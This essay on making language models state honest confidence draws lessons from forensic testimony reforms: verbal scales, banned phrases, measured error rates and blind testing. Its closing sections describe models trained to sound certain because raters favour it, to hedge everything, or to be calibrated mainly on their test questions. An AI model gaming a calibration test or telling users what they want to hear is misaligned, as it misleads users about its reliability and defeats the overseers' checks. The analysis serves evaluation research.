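The proof shows only which behaviour earns the most reward. Training may not produce that behaviour, and the proof doesn't cover questions unlike those in training. MIT EECS's own account, *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, nonetheless describes the proof as a guarantee that models will be accurate and well calibrated.

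The method also needs an answer key, and it trains the model to state its confidence as a percentage in a separate field of the reply. A model could learn to fill in that field accurately and still sound certain in the rest of its answer.

### Instructions for raters and models

Developers still depend on raters, or on models that imitate them, to judge advice, summaries and other answers that no program can check. Telling raters to value justified doubt helps only if they can recognise it. A developer could tell them how often the model answers similar questions correctly. A rater who knew that the model was right 60% of the time would have a reason to prefer "I think it opened in 1932" to "It opened in 1932", even without knowing the date.

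Another option is for an editor or a program to remove hedges and words that express certainty from both answers before raters compare them, much as Leng and colleagues removed the confidence rating before scoring. Raters would then judge the content, and the model would learn how to express confidence from questions with known answers. This would work badly where the caveat is the content, as in a warning that two drugs may interact.

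Developers also ask for honest uncertainty in their published policies. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the spec's five core values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of. Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that the model should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

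OpenAI's new Model Spec drops most of the old rules on style in favour of adapting to what people prefer. This is reasonable for tone and length, but "I think" can be either a matter of style or a statement about the evidence. A model that adapts to users who dislike hedges could drop the informative ones too. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The passage is about working out what users really want rather than about confidence, but the warning also applies to a reward model that penalises doubt.

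In its constitution, which sets out how its model Claude should think and act, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as rules of action and Anthropic's constitution as an appeal to character. Either approach could work, but neither kind of document shows how often a model's wording matches its accuracy. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. The Justice Department backed its language rules with a requirement to check testimony, and a developer could likewise publish how often its model's unhedged statements are wrong.

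### Banned phrases

Banning phrases is the easiest forensic reform to copy, because a program can search every answer for "I'm certain". A laboratory has to obtain a recording or transcript of each trial to check its examiners' testimony.

Training models to stop writing phrases like "I'm certain" would probably achieve little. Mock jurors convicted about as often whether or not the forensic examiner added a phrase about certainty, and players in Zhou and colleagues' game trusted plain statements about as much as emphatic ones. Without the phrase, a model would still make the same claim as a plain statement, which is how most overclaiming by models already appears.

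The Justice Department's ban on statistics without data is more useful. A model that writes "I'm 95% sure" when nobody has tested its percentages is giving a statistic without data, as Arnold Melnikoff did with his figure of 1 in 100. A developer could allow percentages only for the kinds of questions where it has tested their accuracy.

### A fixed verbal scale

Forensic verbal scales give examiners a common vocabulary, but listeners confuse neighbouring phrases, and examiners choose "strong support" for comparisons that don't justify it. Models also use hedges inconsistently.

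A developer can enforce a scale more strictly than a laboratory can. The model could produce a percentage, and a program could insert the phrase assigned to the range that percentage falls in. Three or four phrases would be enough, because people have trouble telling more than that apart. Printing the percentage beside the phrase would also help, because the studies of weak forensic evidence found no backfire effect when the expert gave a number.

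The forensic phrases themselves would be misleading in a chatbot. "Strong support" on the European scale means a likelihood ratio between 1,000 and 10,000, but a claim with that much support can still be improbable if its prior odds were low enough. A user wants to know how likely the answer is to be right, so a chatbot's scale has to describe that probability.

Preference training could also undo the scale. If raters prefer answers marked "almost certain" to answers marked "probably", the model will learn to produce higher percentages. To prevent this, developers would need to hide the percentage from raters and reward it separately, for example with the squared penalty.

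### Evidence and conclusion

Under ENFSI's guideline, examiners report the strength of their findings and leave the conclusion to the court, which has the other evidence.

A chatbot usually can't just report a likelihood ratio and leave the conclusion to someone else. A person who asks when a bridge opened wants a date and has no jury to work it out. The model has to combine whatever it knows into one answer, so it is right to state how probable its conclusion is, although a forensic examiner should avoid doing so.

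The separation is useful when the user has information that the model lacks. Suppose a user asks whether a positive medical test means they have a disease. The test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy people, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 18. If one in 1,000 people like the user has the disease, the result raises the probability to about 2%. If the user has symptoms or was exposed, and one in ten such people has the disease, the result raises it to about 67%. A model that doesn't know which case applies should give the likelihood ratio and explain how the probability of disease depends on the user's risk before the test.

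A model that has searched the web can also list its evidence, for example that a city archive gives 1932 and a newspaper gives 1931, so that the user can check the sources. When a model answers from memory, it has no record of sources to list. Asking it for reasons may produce a plausible explanation that makes the user more confident in the answer than they should be, as in the example from Steyvers and colleagues.

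### Measured error rates and blind tests

Error-rate studies did more than wording rules to show how reliable forensic conclusions are. They found that the likelihood ratio the tests support for a fingerprint identification differs from what people expect.

For models, the most useful figure is the share of answers given at a particular level of confidence that are wrong. This share depends on which questions people ask, much as the corresponding figure in forensic work depends on how often the police have the right suspect. A test that covered only famous bridges would give too low an error rate for someone asking about an obscure one. The developer therefore has to choose categories of questions narrow enough to be relevant and large enough to measure. It should also give the number of test questions, as Lund and Iyer ask forensic witnesses to do.

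Stating the percentage of right answers doesn't ensure that people will use it. Jurors often gave likelihood ratios far too little weight. A percentage is easier to apply, though, because the user doesn't have to combine it with prior odds.

Blind testing carries over particularly well to chatbots because an outsider with an ordinary account can do much of it. Houston's blind tests covered the database search as well as the examiners, and a blind test of a chatbot would likewise cover the search tool, the developer's hidden instructions and the wording that users read. Blind testing is the only one of the forensic practices that would show whether a model that gives accurate percentages on request also hedges appropriately in ordinary conversation.

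### One answer written three ways

Take the question about the bridge again. The model could answer in any of these ways:

- **Plain:** "It opened in 1932."
- **Vague hedge:** "I think it opened in 1932, but I'm not sure."
- **Scaled, with an error rate:** "Probably 1932 (about 60% likely). In a test of 500 questions about the opening dates of small bridges, 300 of the answers marked this way were right."

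The test in the last version is invented, and for simplicity all 500 answers had the same mark.

Suppose a museum wants to print the date on a sign. Correcting a wrong sign would cost $300, and a call to the city archive would take $15 of someone's time, so the call is worth making if the chance of a mistake is above 5%. A curator who takes the plain answer to be 97% reliable won't call, although trusting it costs $120 on average. The vague hedge would probably prompt the call, since players in Zhou and colleagues' game usually looked up hedged answers.

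The scaled answer is more useful when the decision is closer. If the date is for a leaflet that costs only $30 to reprint, the curator should call only if the chance of a mistake is above 50%. At 60% confidence, the expected loss is $12, so the curator should use the date. At 40% confidence, it is $18, so the curator should call. "I'm not sure" fits both cases, so it doesn't help the curator choose.

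The error rate is a check on the model's percentage. If only 225 of the 500 answers were right, the curator should rely on the measured 45% rather than the model's 60%. With 500 questions, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, small enough to tell the two figures apart.

The scaled answer is also the longest, and most people asking about a bridge don't need a test report. An app could show the phrase and percentage in the answer and put the test results behind a link. The developer should add these details after the model has written its answer, because if raters compared the three versions without knowing the date, many would probably choose the plain one, and training would then teach the model to leave out the information that the curator needs.

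### Limits of the analogy

Models are much easier to test and correct than examiners. Measuring an error rate of about 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 independent questions, more than twice the number of comparisons in the 2011 fingerprint study. That study needed 169 examiners, while a developer can put all the questions to a single model. Writing questions with reliable answers is the expensive part, and the developer has to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

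Retraining also corrects every copy of a model at once, which no forensic reform could do for examiners. But a mistake in training spreads just as quickly, so when millions of people use the same model, they all get the same miscalibration. In forensics, bad habits in one laboratory didn't affect every trial, since state and local hair examiners overstated their findings less often than the FBI's did.

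In a criminal trial, a judge can exclude testimony and the opposing side has a reason to attack it. These safeguards often failed, but in a mock trial, fewer jurors convicted when the defence called its own expert. A chatbot's user hears only one side. A developer could add a second model to look for mistakes, but models trained on similar text and rewards may make the same mistakes. Asking for criticism can also produce indiscriminate doubt, as it did with GPT-5.2-Codex in Kaddour and colleagues' programming experiment.

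### Blanket hedging and training to the test

A developer under pressure to prevent overclaiming could make the model hedge every answer. If reviewers counted only overstatements, as the FBI's reviewers did, that model would get a perfect score. But users couldn't tell which answers were uncertain, and they would learn to skip the hedges. A review of a model's answers should therefore count unnecessary hedges as well as missing ones.

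Training on the squared penalty discourages blanket hedging, but selecting models by calibration error alone doesn't. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half its questions and 30% on the rest. If it states 60% confidence every time, its expected calibration error is zero. Under the squared penalty, however, its average reward is 0.36, compared with 0.45 if it states 90% and 30% where they apply.

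Any published measure also gives developers a reason to improve the score without improving ordinary answers. A developer that writes its own calibration test has an incentive to make it easy, as vendors of forensic proficiency tests do. Even an honest developer can produce a model that is calibrated mainly on the test. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the calibration error was seven times higher on other collections of questions than on questions like those used in training.

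Developers who select models by calibration error alone can also end up choosing a less accurate one. In an experiment with mathematics problems, Damani and colleagues first had the model imitate 500 examples of careful uncertainty analysis, then applied the squared penalty. On unfamiliar questions, this version had a lower calibration error than the one without the examples (0.18 against 0.25), but it was less accurate (43.8% against 50.9%).

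Developers could report accuracy alongside calibration and have people outside the training team write the test questions. They would also have to replace the questions regularly, because after developers have used a set to guide several rounds of training, it no longer shows how the model handles new questions.
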